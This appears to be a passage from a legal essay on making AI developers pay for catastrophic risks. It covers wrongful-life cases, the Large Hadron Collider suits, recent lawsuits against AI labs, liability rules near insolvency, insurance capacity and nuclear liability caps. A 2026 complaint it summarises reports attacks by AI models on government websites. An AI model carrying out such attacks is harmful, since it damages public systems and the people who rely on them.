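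The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), argued that the comparison is less mysterious than judges made it sound. A jury can look at the child's actual life and ask whether a reasonable person acting for the child would prefer that it had never begun, which doesn't require knowing what nonexistence is like. The answer may well be yes for the few lives that are short and contain almost nothing but pain. Judges and families already make a similar decision when they withdraw treatment from someone who can't speak for himself.

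Feinberg's test would not help most plaintiffs, because on his view a person whose life is worth living has not been harmed by the negligence that led to it. The test would probably help Shauna Curlender but not Joy Turpin, because a deaf child can have a good life. It also leaves the second half of the computation problem unsolved, since a jury that thinks a life is worse than nonexistence must still put a dollar amount on the difference.

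### People who never come to exist

After a near miss from an AI system, a jury applying Weil's proposal would need to estimate the expected uncompensable harm by multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by its size. No court has ruled on whether damages for a catastrophe can include people who never come to exist, so a judge would have to reason from cases such as wrongful-life suits.

The wrongful-life cases are nearly the reverse of the extinction problem. Joy Turpin sued over having been born, whereas extinction would prevent the existence of people who might have been glad to exist. The duty ground therefore gives little reason to exclude future people from N. The plaintiff in a near-miss case would be a living person with an injury of her own, and the developer's duty to her would be enough to start the suit. The jury would consider future people only when calculating punitive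 damages.

The judges who relied on the sanctity of life, holding that life with severe defects is better than no life, were comparing existence and nonexistence for someone who already existed. The Supreme Court of New Jersey asked what Jeffrey Gleitman would have chosen. Their reasoning seems to favour counting people who are never conceived, since it implies that a world that loses billions of ordinary lives has lost a great deal. But when people are never conceived, there is no one to ask or to owe anything to, and no particular person has missed out.

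Fuchsberg gave the clearest legal version of this objection in *Becker v. Schwartz*. He agreed with the majority that the children should lose. He wrote that a tort requires an individual whose interests have suffered, and he saw no way to show that the infants' interests had. The difficulty of calculating their damages was not his reason. The objection is debatable when the plaintiff is a child in pain, but much stronger when no child exists.

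If courts treated the failure to create a person as an injury, a couple who decided against a third child would have injured someone, and a company that sold contraceptives would have injured millions. Courts have moved in the opposite direction. In *Custodio v. Bauer* (1967), a California court let parents sue over a failed sterilisation that led to the birth of a healthy tenth child, treating the birth as something the doctor should have prevented.

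The courts in *Gleitman* and *Turpin* were deciding how to compensate a plaintiff, so they had to compare the plaintiff's position with what it would otherwise have been. Punitive damages meant for deterrence, however, don't compensate anyone for the extra harm, so no injured person has to receive them. Society can care about whether there is a next generation without supposing that its unborn members have claims, and a developer that puts that generation at risk endangers something people value.

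The reply shows why a legislature might want to include future people, but not that a court would. If the law doesn't recognise the absence of a future person as harm, the defendant has not escaped any liability for it, so Polinsky and Shavell's case for extra damages doesn't apply. Jasen thought that even the milder problem of valuing an impaired life against nonexistence needed a new formula that was "best reserved for legislative, rather than judicial, attention".

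The objection that damages cannot be computed applies almost entirely to extinction as well. Jurors know roughly what it is like to lose an arm, and regulators have studied what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Nobody has comparable evidence about the dollar value of being conceived, because nobody has ever been able to pay for it. The jury would also have to decide how many future people there would have been. In the table, the chance of extinction is always one in a million and the value of a life is always $10 million, so only the number of people counted changes. The two rows with discounting assume 130 million births a year forever and give less weight to later births, much as courts discount a plaintiff's lost future earnings.

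| People counted | Equivalent number of lives | N |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | $80 billion |
| Plus future births, discounted at 3 percent a year | 12.3 billion | $123 billion |
| Plus as many future people as are now alive | 16 billion | $160 billion |
| Plus future births, discounted at 1 percent a year | 21 billion | $210 billion |
| The number implied by RealClearScience's $150 quintillion total | 3 quadrillion | $30 quadrillion |

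The last figure is 375,000 times the first, although the developer's conduct and the risk it took are the same in every row. With a discount rate of 3 percent, all future generations add only about half as much to the total as the people now alive. With no discounting and a long enough assumed future for humanity, the people now alive account for a negligible share of the total. Experts for the plaintiff and the defendant could both use respectable methods and still disagree by a factor of thousands, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

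Jurors could avoid part of the difficulty by counting what the living would lose. Many people want grandchildren, or want the things they have worked on to continue after them. Because these people exist, their claim is more like the parents' claim in a wrongful-birth case. But they would also die in an extinction, and the loss of their descendants is hard to separate from the loss of their own lives. California's courts have been cautious about much simpler losses. In two 1977 cases, the state's Supreme Court refused to let children recover for the lost affection of an injured parent, or parents for that of an injured child, partly because such losses are hard to measure.

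A sympathetic court might instead follow the compromise in *Turpin*, where the court awarded the damages it could measure and refused those that required a comparison with nonexistence. For an extinction risk, that would mean counting the eight billion people now alive, whose deaths courts and regulators already have rough ways to price, and leaving out everyone who would have come later. A developer would then pay too little if future generations matter as much as many philosophers think they do. But a one-in-a-million risk would still give the jury a figure of $80 billion, and the defendant's lawyers could not object that most of it was for people who would never exist.

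## The Large Hadron Collider suits: asking a court to act before the catastrophe

Nobody can sue after an extinction, but somebody might be able to sue beforehand for an *injunction*, a court order telling the defendant to do something or to stop. An injunction seems to suit harm that cannot be compensated, because it works even if the defendant has no money, and judges grant injunctions when damages would come too late to help. In 2008 two men in Hawaii asked for an injunction against the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared could destroy the world.

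### The suit in Hawaii

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border. It belongs to CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, and smashes beams of particles together so that physicists can study the fragments. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Honolulu on 21 March 2008, a few months before the machine first ran. A post on the legal blog Conflict of Laws described them as a Spanish science writer and a retired American radiation safety officer. It suggested that any court would have jurisdiction to prevent the end of the world, since the effects would reach even Hawaii.

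The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii set out the plaintiffs' fears in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The collisions might produce a *strangelet*, a speck of hypothetical matter that would start a runaway reaction and turn the Earth into one large strangelet. They might also produce a tiny black hole, into which the Earth would fall, or a magnetic monopole, a never-observed particle with a single magnetic pole, which would start a different runaway reaction.

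The two men sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped build the collider. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, they wanted the court to block its start until there was a safety report and an environmental assessment. Wagner thought an order against the Americans would be enough to shut it down, because they helped supply the magnets.

The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental impact before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The catastrophe they feared would presumably count as a significant effect, so the case depended on whether the collider was a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and had a non-voting seat on CERN's council. Judges in an earlier case had found that 10 percent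 was too little to make a project federal. Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit on 26 September 2008. She read a brief from three physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, but never decided whether the collider was dangerous. She wrote that Congress had not passed the Act so that this debate could "proceed in federal court", and that it belonged in politics.

Wagner appealed, and by the time the appeal judges ruled, in August 2010, the collider had been running at record energies for nearly five months. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page opinion that does not bind later courts, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he lacked standing. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would fix the problem. Wagner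 failed on all three:

- He had shown only that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.
- The destruction of the Earth would not be attributable to the US government's failure to write an environmental report.
- CERN controlled the collider and was not a party to the case, because nobody had properly served it with the papers, so an order in Wagner's favour would have changed nothing.

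The second and third problems came from suing the wrong defendant. Someone who sued an American AI developer in California could avoid them but would still face the first problem.

### The German suit

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, believed that at worst the planet had less than five years left. She asked the German courts to make the German government press for a limit on the collider's energy. The government was a better defendant because Germany is a member of CERN and votes on its council.

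Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), declined to take up her complaint but engaged with the problem more than the American judges had. It agreed that she could not be expected to wait for a full trial, because the collider would reach the energy she feared long before the trial ended, and if her fears were correct, she would then lose her rights for good. It also said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state has to step in, and that a scientific project may go ahead only if current science practically rules out an apocalypse.

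She lost because she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...", as the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) translated the ruling. Some of her supporting ideas had never been published or even worked out in outline. The physicists had several independent reasons for confidence. Any black holes should evaporate at once. Even if they did not, cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth. White dwarfs and neutron stars, which such black holes ought to have destroyed, also still existed.

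The court held that anyone warning of a disaster must explain how it could happen, however large the disaster would be. Otherwise, opponents could stop any experiment by inventing a catastrophe. It said judges should check whether the government had looked at the science responsibly, not settle the science themselves. A later court in North Rhine-Westphalia also found no hazard, relying on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

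Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the collider from nuclear power. In its earlier nuclear cases, everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and argued about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the German government denied that there was any danger. Advanced AI falls between the two. Nobody has shown how an AI system would cause extinction the way physicists can show what radiation does to a cell, but the people who run AI companies have warned of the danger, which CERN's scientists never did.

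### What the judge would have had to decide

No American court ever ruled on whether the collider was safe. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson works through the decision that the judges had avoided. An American judge who is asked for a preliminary injunction normally considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, which side would suffer more from a mistake, and what the public interest requires. Johnson argues that this analysis starts to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies stopping the machine, and the judge would have to stop every experiment for which someone can describe a way it might destroy the planet.

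Putting a finite price on extinction gives a court only limited help. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, and at $10 million each their lives come to $67 quadrillion. If running the collider was worth the $5.84 billion it cost to build, which is a crude assumption, stopping it would have been the better choice if the chance of disaster was above about one in 11 million. To let it run, a judge would have had to find that the chance was lower than that, with no record of earlier collider disasters from which to estimate it. A physicist might testify that the chance was one in a billion, but the chance of a mistake in the physicist's reasoning is surely higher than that.

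Judges also can't check the physics, and most of the people who can have careers that depend on particle accelerators. Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety assurance instead. They can ask how settled the underlying theory is, whether the scientific work was careful, whether the reviewers were credulous or negligent, and whether money or loyalty influenced them. Courts routinely ask similar questions about expert witnesses. The questions would have been relevant here because the main safety report came from CERN's own safety assessment group.

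I find this proposal sensible for an injunction, because a judge who distrusted the report could order an independent one before the machine started. It is less useful for setting damages, because a jury needs the probability of catastrophe to calculate N. A biased committee can be right, and finding out that it was biased doesn't tell the jury whether that probability was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

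### Damages for being put at risk

A plaintiff might seek damages for the risk itself, but American courts mostly refuse to award them when the risk has not caused harm. For a one-in-a-million chance of death, the damages would be about $10 a person, which a class action could in principle collect.

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a New York commuter railway, spent about an hour a day for three years working among asbestos-insulated pipes in the tunnels of Grand Central Terminal, where he was often covered in dust. He was not ill, but his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms, and could not receive a lump sum for future check-ups. The case arose under a federal statute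 for railway workers, but the court relied on general principles of tort law. It worried about how many people might sue, since tens of millions of Americans had been exposed to substances that might justify medical tests. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is ten thousand times each person's share in the AI example.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made such claims even harder to bring in federal court. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked thousands of customers as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, after comparing only their first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of one of these alerts. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,000, most of it in punitive damages. But TransUnion had sent the false alerts to businesses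 for only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 had no standing to seek damages over the alerts, because the risk they had run had not materialised. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which is ordinarily "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The prospect of punitive damages did not give them standing without an injury.

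Under the court's ruling, someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk may still seek an injunction, and a risk may support damages if it causes a separate harm now, possibly including emotional distress.

Some state courts also allow *medical monitoring*, in which the defendant pays for tests to catch a disease early. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town had drunk water polluted by the town's landfill. The state's Supreme Court refused to compensate them for their increased risk of disease, because nobody could quantify it, but let them recover the cost of regular medical examinations. California's Supreme Court accepted such claims in 1993, but New York's highest court rejected one from healthy long-term smokers in 2013.

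Like the special damages in *Turpin*, these awards cover an expense that a court can price. But their size depends on the price of the tests. Two residents who need the same annual scan get the same money even if one is five times as likely to fall ill, so the defendant pays very little for making a risk worse. Also, no scan would warn a person of extinction in time to prevent it.

### Suits to stop AI development

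Several plaintiffs have asked American courts to halt or pause AI development, arguing in part that it might kill everyone. In June 2023, a group of anonymous plaintiffs accused OpenAI of stealing personal data and asked a federal court in California to freeze development of its products. Their complaint compared society to passengers on a plane that many experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of crashing, according to *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, in Courthouse News. They dropped the case that September. In May 2024, another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, dismissed a similar class action, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told them they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action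 Over Web Scraping* (2024) reported.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, had already tried the political process that Judge Gillmor recommended. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he writes that he spent two years working with state legislators on AI safety bills, which died soon after they were introduced. In May 2025 he sued in the same federal court as Sancho and Wagner, asking the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures.

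The court dismissed his complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and the judge emphasized each "could", "may" and "potential" in Hunt's allegations. If a plaintiff waits until an AI catastrophe is certainly impending, it may be too late for an injunction to help. The judge also held that Hunt's fears were not personal to him, since AI would affect other residents of Hawaii in the same way, and that his expertise did not change this. That reasoning should matter less for extinction, because a person's own death is a concrete injury even if everyone else dies too, whereas Hunt had complained mainly of damage to the state's economy, culture and politics. Finally, an order against OpenAI alone would have left its competitors free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt filed an amended complaint that October. OpenAI replied that potential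 future harms still did not count as an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

The most ambitious suit avoids some of these problems. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, as Athrappully (2026) reported in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Their complaint cites Anthropic's statement to financial regulators that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also point to harm that has already happened, including attacks by AI models on government websites, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, in the Hindustan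 Times. When those reports appeared, the case was a few days old and no judge had ruled on it.

The groups sued in a California state court, where the federal rules on standing don't apply. But they rely on California's unfair competition law, which since 2004 has required a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time to fighting the practice it complains of, which these groups may well be able to show. The law lets private plaintiffs win an injunction or get their own money back, but it doesn't let them recover damages. If the groups win, the companies will have to stop the practices at issue, but they won't have to pay for the risks they have already taken. State attorneys general, who don't need a personal injury to sue under consumer protection laws, have asked for similar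 orders against OpenAI.

A patient injured when an AI system disrupts a hospital could get into court much more easily than any of these plaintiffs. She has a present injury, she can name the company responsible, and money would help her, so nobody would question her standing to sue for her own loss. Under the proposals to charge developers for uncompensable harm, a plaintiff like her would bring the suit, and the court would add punitive damages for the risk to people who were not injured.

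## How much a frontier AI developer could pay

Charging developers for uncompensable harm means adding very large sums to ordinary injury cases. As with a judgment for a million deaths, any part of the award that the developer can't pay gives it no more reason to be careful. How much it can pay depends on its wealth and how much insurance it can buy.

### The judgment-proof model

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard treatment of parties that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) summarises its conclusion as being that such parties will disregard any liability above their assets. The 2024 paper is about start-ups that sell legal advice from AI systems. Such a company can serve thousands of customers with very little capital, so one systematic error could produce claims worth many times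 what it owns.

Call the harm *H* and the firm's assets *A*. The total cost to society includes the probability of harm times *H*, but if *H* is larger than *A*, a firm under strict liability will minimise something else:

firm's total cost = cost of care + probability of harm × *A*.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. An $80 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million, so it would be well worth taking. But because the developer can pay at most $10 billion, the precaution would reduce its expected payment under strict liability only from $100 million to $50 million. The developer would be spending $80 million to save $50 million, so it has no purely financial reason to take the precaution.

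Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a developer that took the precaution owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, if courts treat the precaution as reasonable care and can tell whether the developer took it. The precaution then saves the developer the full $100 million, which is more than it costs.

| Total cost, in millions of dollars | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
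| To society | 1,000 | 580 |
| To the developer, under strict liability | 100 | 130 |
| To the developer, under negligence | 100 | 80 |

Half of the risk remains after the precaution. A careful developer is still liable for that half under strict liability but not under negligence, so being careful is worth $50 million more under negligence. With these numbers, the precaution pays for itself only if the developer has more than $16 billion under strict liability, or more than $8 billion under negligence, so the choice of rule matters only for developers with wealth between those amounts. A developer with $5 billion would skip the precaution under either rule.

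### Negligence or strict liability near insolvency

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses this reasoning to defend negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the safer release and $5 trillion after the other, more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer has, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. For a developer with $500 billion, a 10-percentage-point improvement in that chance would be worth $500 million in expectation.

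Ramakrishnan also expects the liability rule to affect who has influence inside the company. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the leadership that following the best testing practices gives some protection against bankruptcy. The general counsel couldn't make that argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan thinks more decisions would then fall to businesspeople and programmers who may care less about the danger.

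A footnote in his article gives a more detailed example, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can adopt one of three safety regimes. The table adds the cost of each regime to society and to the developer, in millions of dollars, assuming that a developer who meets the legal standard of care owes nothing.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, advanced regime required | Developer's cost: negligence, comprehensive regime required |
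|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care tracks the reduction in risk. His numbers support this only for the advanced regime. The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but it costs $200 million, and a developer with $5 billion can adopt the basic regime and risk bankruptcy at an expected total cost of only $60 million. This developer would therefore adopt the basic regime if the court required the comprehensive one, but would adopt the advanced regime if the court required only that. Adopting the comprehensive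 regime would make financial sense for the developer only if it had more than $30 billion under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts applying negligence look only at marginal precautions, not at the decision to build and release a system at all. Some failures may come from emergent behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. In such a case, Weil writes, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken.

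Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Courts don't ask whether a driver should have taken a shorter route. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms that accept the ordinary risks of driving, and says no such norm covers the release of a model that might do serious harm. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies all claimed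 to have taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a dangerous system it could not control would be inviting punitive damages.

He is probably right that a plaintiff could get such a claim to a jury. Winning would be harder than the drug case suggests, because a frontier model may be useful to millions of people, while a drug too harmful for anyone has no satisfied users. A jury deciding negligence would have to weigh those benefits, which Ramakrishnan considers a virtue of the rule.

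Insolvency also weakens the effect of Weil's alternative, strict liability, on the decision to release. In the first example, the developer with $10 billion would release its system under strict liability if it expected to earn more than $100 million from it, and under negligence if it expected to earn more than $80 million. If those earnings measure what the system is worth to society, the developer should release it only if it expects to earn more than $580 million. Moving from negligence to strict liability therefore closes only $20 million of a $500 million gap. Strict liability can make a developer reconsider a whole project only if the developer could pay for most of the harm, which is partly why Weil combines it with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages after near misses.

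Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove while still rewarding care. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as stealing or encouraging a suicide, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either way, the developer might still escape liability by being careful, so it would have some reason to reduce the size of a disaster that would otherwise bankrupt it.

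### What insurers will cover

Insurance could raise the amount a developer could pay. Weil put the largest liability policies at about $10 billion, but Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the largest single property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, and Trout estimates that the most any of them could assemble is $20 billion. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

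The insurance industry as a whole has much more money. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion, but this already backs policies on homes, cars and businesses. Covering a single developer up to the $1 trillion ceiling that Weil used in his article would take nearly all of it. On AXRP, he said that courts should start with a low ceiling and let developers prove that they can pay more. If a developer showed that it had a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

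Most developers' existing policies would pay far less than $20 billion in a catastrophe. Trout describes three types that might cover harm done by an AI system: general liability insurance, insurance for professional errors by technology companies, and some cyber insurance. Brokers generally expect these to cover the small accidents that have happened so far, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. But policies limit the payment for a single mistake. If a breach exposes the data of 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, a policy with a $5 million limit per claim pays at most $5 million in total. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so if a developer's system brought down a power grid, its insurance might pay nothing.

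Insurers have also begun to exclude AI more broadly. Few older policies mention AI, so the parties argue over whether general wording covers it, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. In 2025, more insurers wrote explicit exclusions. That year Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to the industry, prepared exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

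The effect reaches companies that use AI as well as those that build it. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) modelled how much firms selling expert services could credibly promise to pay if their work proved wrong, across six kinds of work in four jurisdictions. In eight of the 24 combinations, the January exclusions changed the tighter limit on that amount from legal doctrine to the firm's ability to pay. These results come from a consultant's model rather than observed claims, but they suggest that the exclusions matter most for firms without large reserves of their own.

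Investors might supply some of the missing cover through catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance, receive high interest while nothing goes wrong, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Weil estimate that five leading developers might each pay $10 million a year for such cover. If investors wanted a return of 10 to 14 percent, the combined $50 million a year would support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, far less than the $20 billion that Trout thinks a company could insure conventionally.

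A developer has little financial reason to buy cover beyond its own assets. If a developer with $10 billion buys a $50 billion policy, it is paying mostly to protect the victims, since bankruptcy protects its owners from the other $40 billion. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives this as a reason to make insurance compulsory. Weil also concedes that insurers are judgment-proof for the most extreme risks, meaning they could not pay the full damages. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more reason than the developer to include the catastrophe's full cost in the premium.

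### What the companies are worth

Trout also considered whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion judgment from their own resources. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, because they have assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. He was much less sure about the start-ups. When he wrote, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion and investors had valued it at about $60 billion. OpenAI had taken in $3.7 billion in 2024 while reportedly losing $5 billion, and investors had valued it at $300 billion. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion debt would probably bankrupt the smaller start-ups, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would survive only if investors gave them more money.

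Those figures are now far out of date. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Reuters also relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. None of these figures is audited. The revenue figures project a recent rate over a whole year, so for a fast-growing company they are higher than its revenue over the past twelve months. A valuation is the price per share in a funding round multiplied by the number of shares, and $1.4 trillion was the valuation OpenAI hoped to get.

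Even so, $20 billion is less than four months' revenue for either company at the reported rates. Most of that revenue goes on computing and staff, but lenders and investors would have good reason to help such a fast-growing company pay a debt of that size. The point at which OpenAI and Anthropic become judgment-proof has therefore probably risen well above $20 billion since Trout wrote. In the first example, a developer that could pay $100 billion would take the $80 million precaution under either rule. For these companies, the argument that negligence works better near insolvency now applies mainly to larger disasters.

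Investors who value OpenAI at $852 billion are paying mostly for profits they expect years from now, and a catastrophe caused by its systems could destroy that expectation before any court ruled. Developers' valuations therefore shouldn't be treated as money available to victims. Suppose OpenAI caused $100 billion of harm. If investors still believed in its future, it could sell new shares worth about an eighth of the company and compensate all the victims. If governments banned its products or customers abandoned them, the whole company might be worth $30 billion, and the victims could collect no more than that.

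Victims might well collect less. Trout notes that the start-ups' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or consist of what their employees know. Intangible assets often lose much of their value when a company fails, and the employees can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to move to Microsoft when the board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The buyers in a forced sale would probably be other AI companies, and Reti and Weil expect a severe AI disaster to cause "a sharp repricing of AI equities". If OpenAI caused the disaster, its rivals could therefore have less money to bid for its assets.

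A high valuation can still make a company careful. If a disaster destroys an $852 billion company, its owners lose $852 billion, even if the victims recover almost none of it. Trout similarly criticizes the judgment-proof model for counting only a firm's current financial assets and leaving out future profits, the privileges a firm loses in bankruptcy and anything its leaders value besides money. He doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash for accidents.

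But much of this loss would follow from the disaster itself, with or without a lawsuit, and it stops growing once the company is worthless. The hope of enormous profits from getting there first also gives developers a reason to be less careful. Trout thinks this race distorts developers' decisions more than their inability to pay does. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributes developers' underinvestment in safety to the race, their inability to pay, and slow regulation.

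Trout chose $20 billion to find out how much insurance could help, so his conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main distortion is weak evidence about larger catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic outcomes included losses of over $100 billion or more than a million deaths. OpenAI might conceivably pay $100 billion, but the $10 trillion for a million deaths is about seven times the valuation it was hoping for.

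Weil uses COVID-19 as a comparison, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table shows how much of that sum, and of a $100 billion harm, various sources of money could cover. The OpenAI row unrealistically assumes that the disaster would not reduce the company's valuation and that victims could collect the full amount.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $100 billion | Share of $16 trillion |
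|---|---|---|---|
| First AI catastrophe bonds, upper estimate | $500 million | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Largest liability policies, according to Weil | $10 billion | 10% | 0.06% |
| Most that one company could insure, according to Trout | $20 billion | 20% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's whole valuation in March 2026 | $852 billion | All of it | 5% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | All of it | 7% |

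Congress faced a smaller version of this gap in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors but no insurer would cover the worst possible accident.

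## Three Mile Island and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear technology in the United States was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. The companies worried that lawsuits after a single accident could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. As the US Supreme Court recounted in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), regulators could require a plant's operator to carry up to $60 million of private insurance. The government would pay the next $500 million of damages, and nobody would owe anything above $560 million. The Supreme Court upheld this cap in 1978. Congress designed the Act to expire after ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently until the end of 2065.

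In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but little radiation escaped. The accident is a rare example of a near miss in an industry with capped liability.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site. If damages exceed $500 million, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This is called a *retrospective premium* because operators owe it only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these premiums could raise about $15 billion.

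A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress decides whether to pay the victims and where to find the money. The table shows how the industry has taken over the government's original share. The 1979 column uses an NRC explainer from that year, which put total private cover at $475 million.

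| Source of money for one accident | 1957 | 1979 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| Payments from all operators | None | $335 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $85 million | None fixed in advance |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

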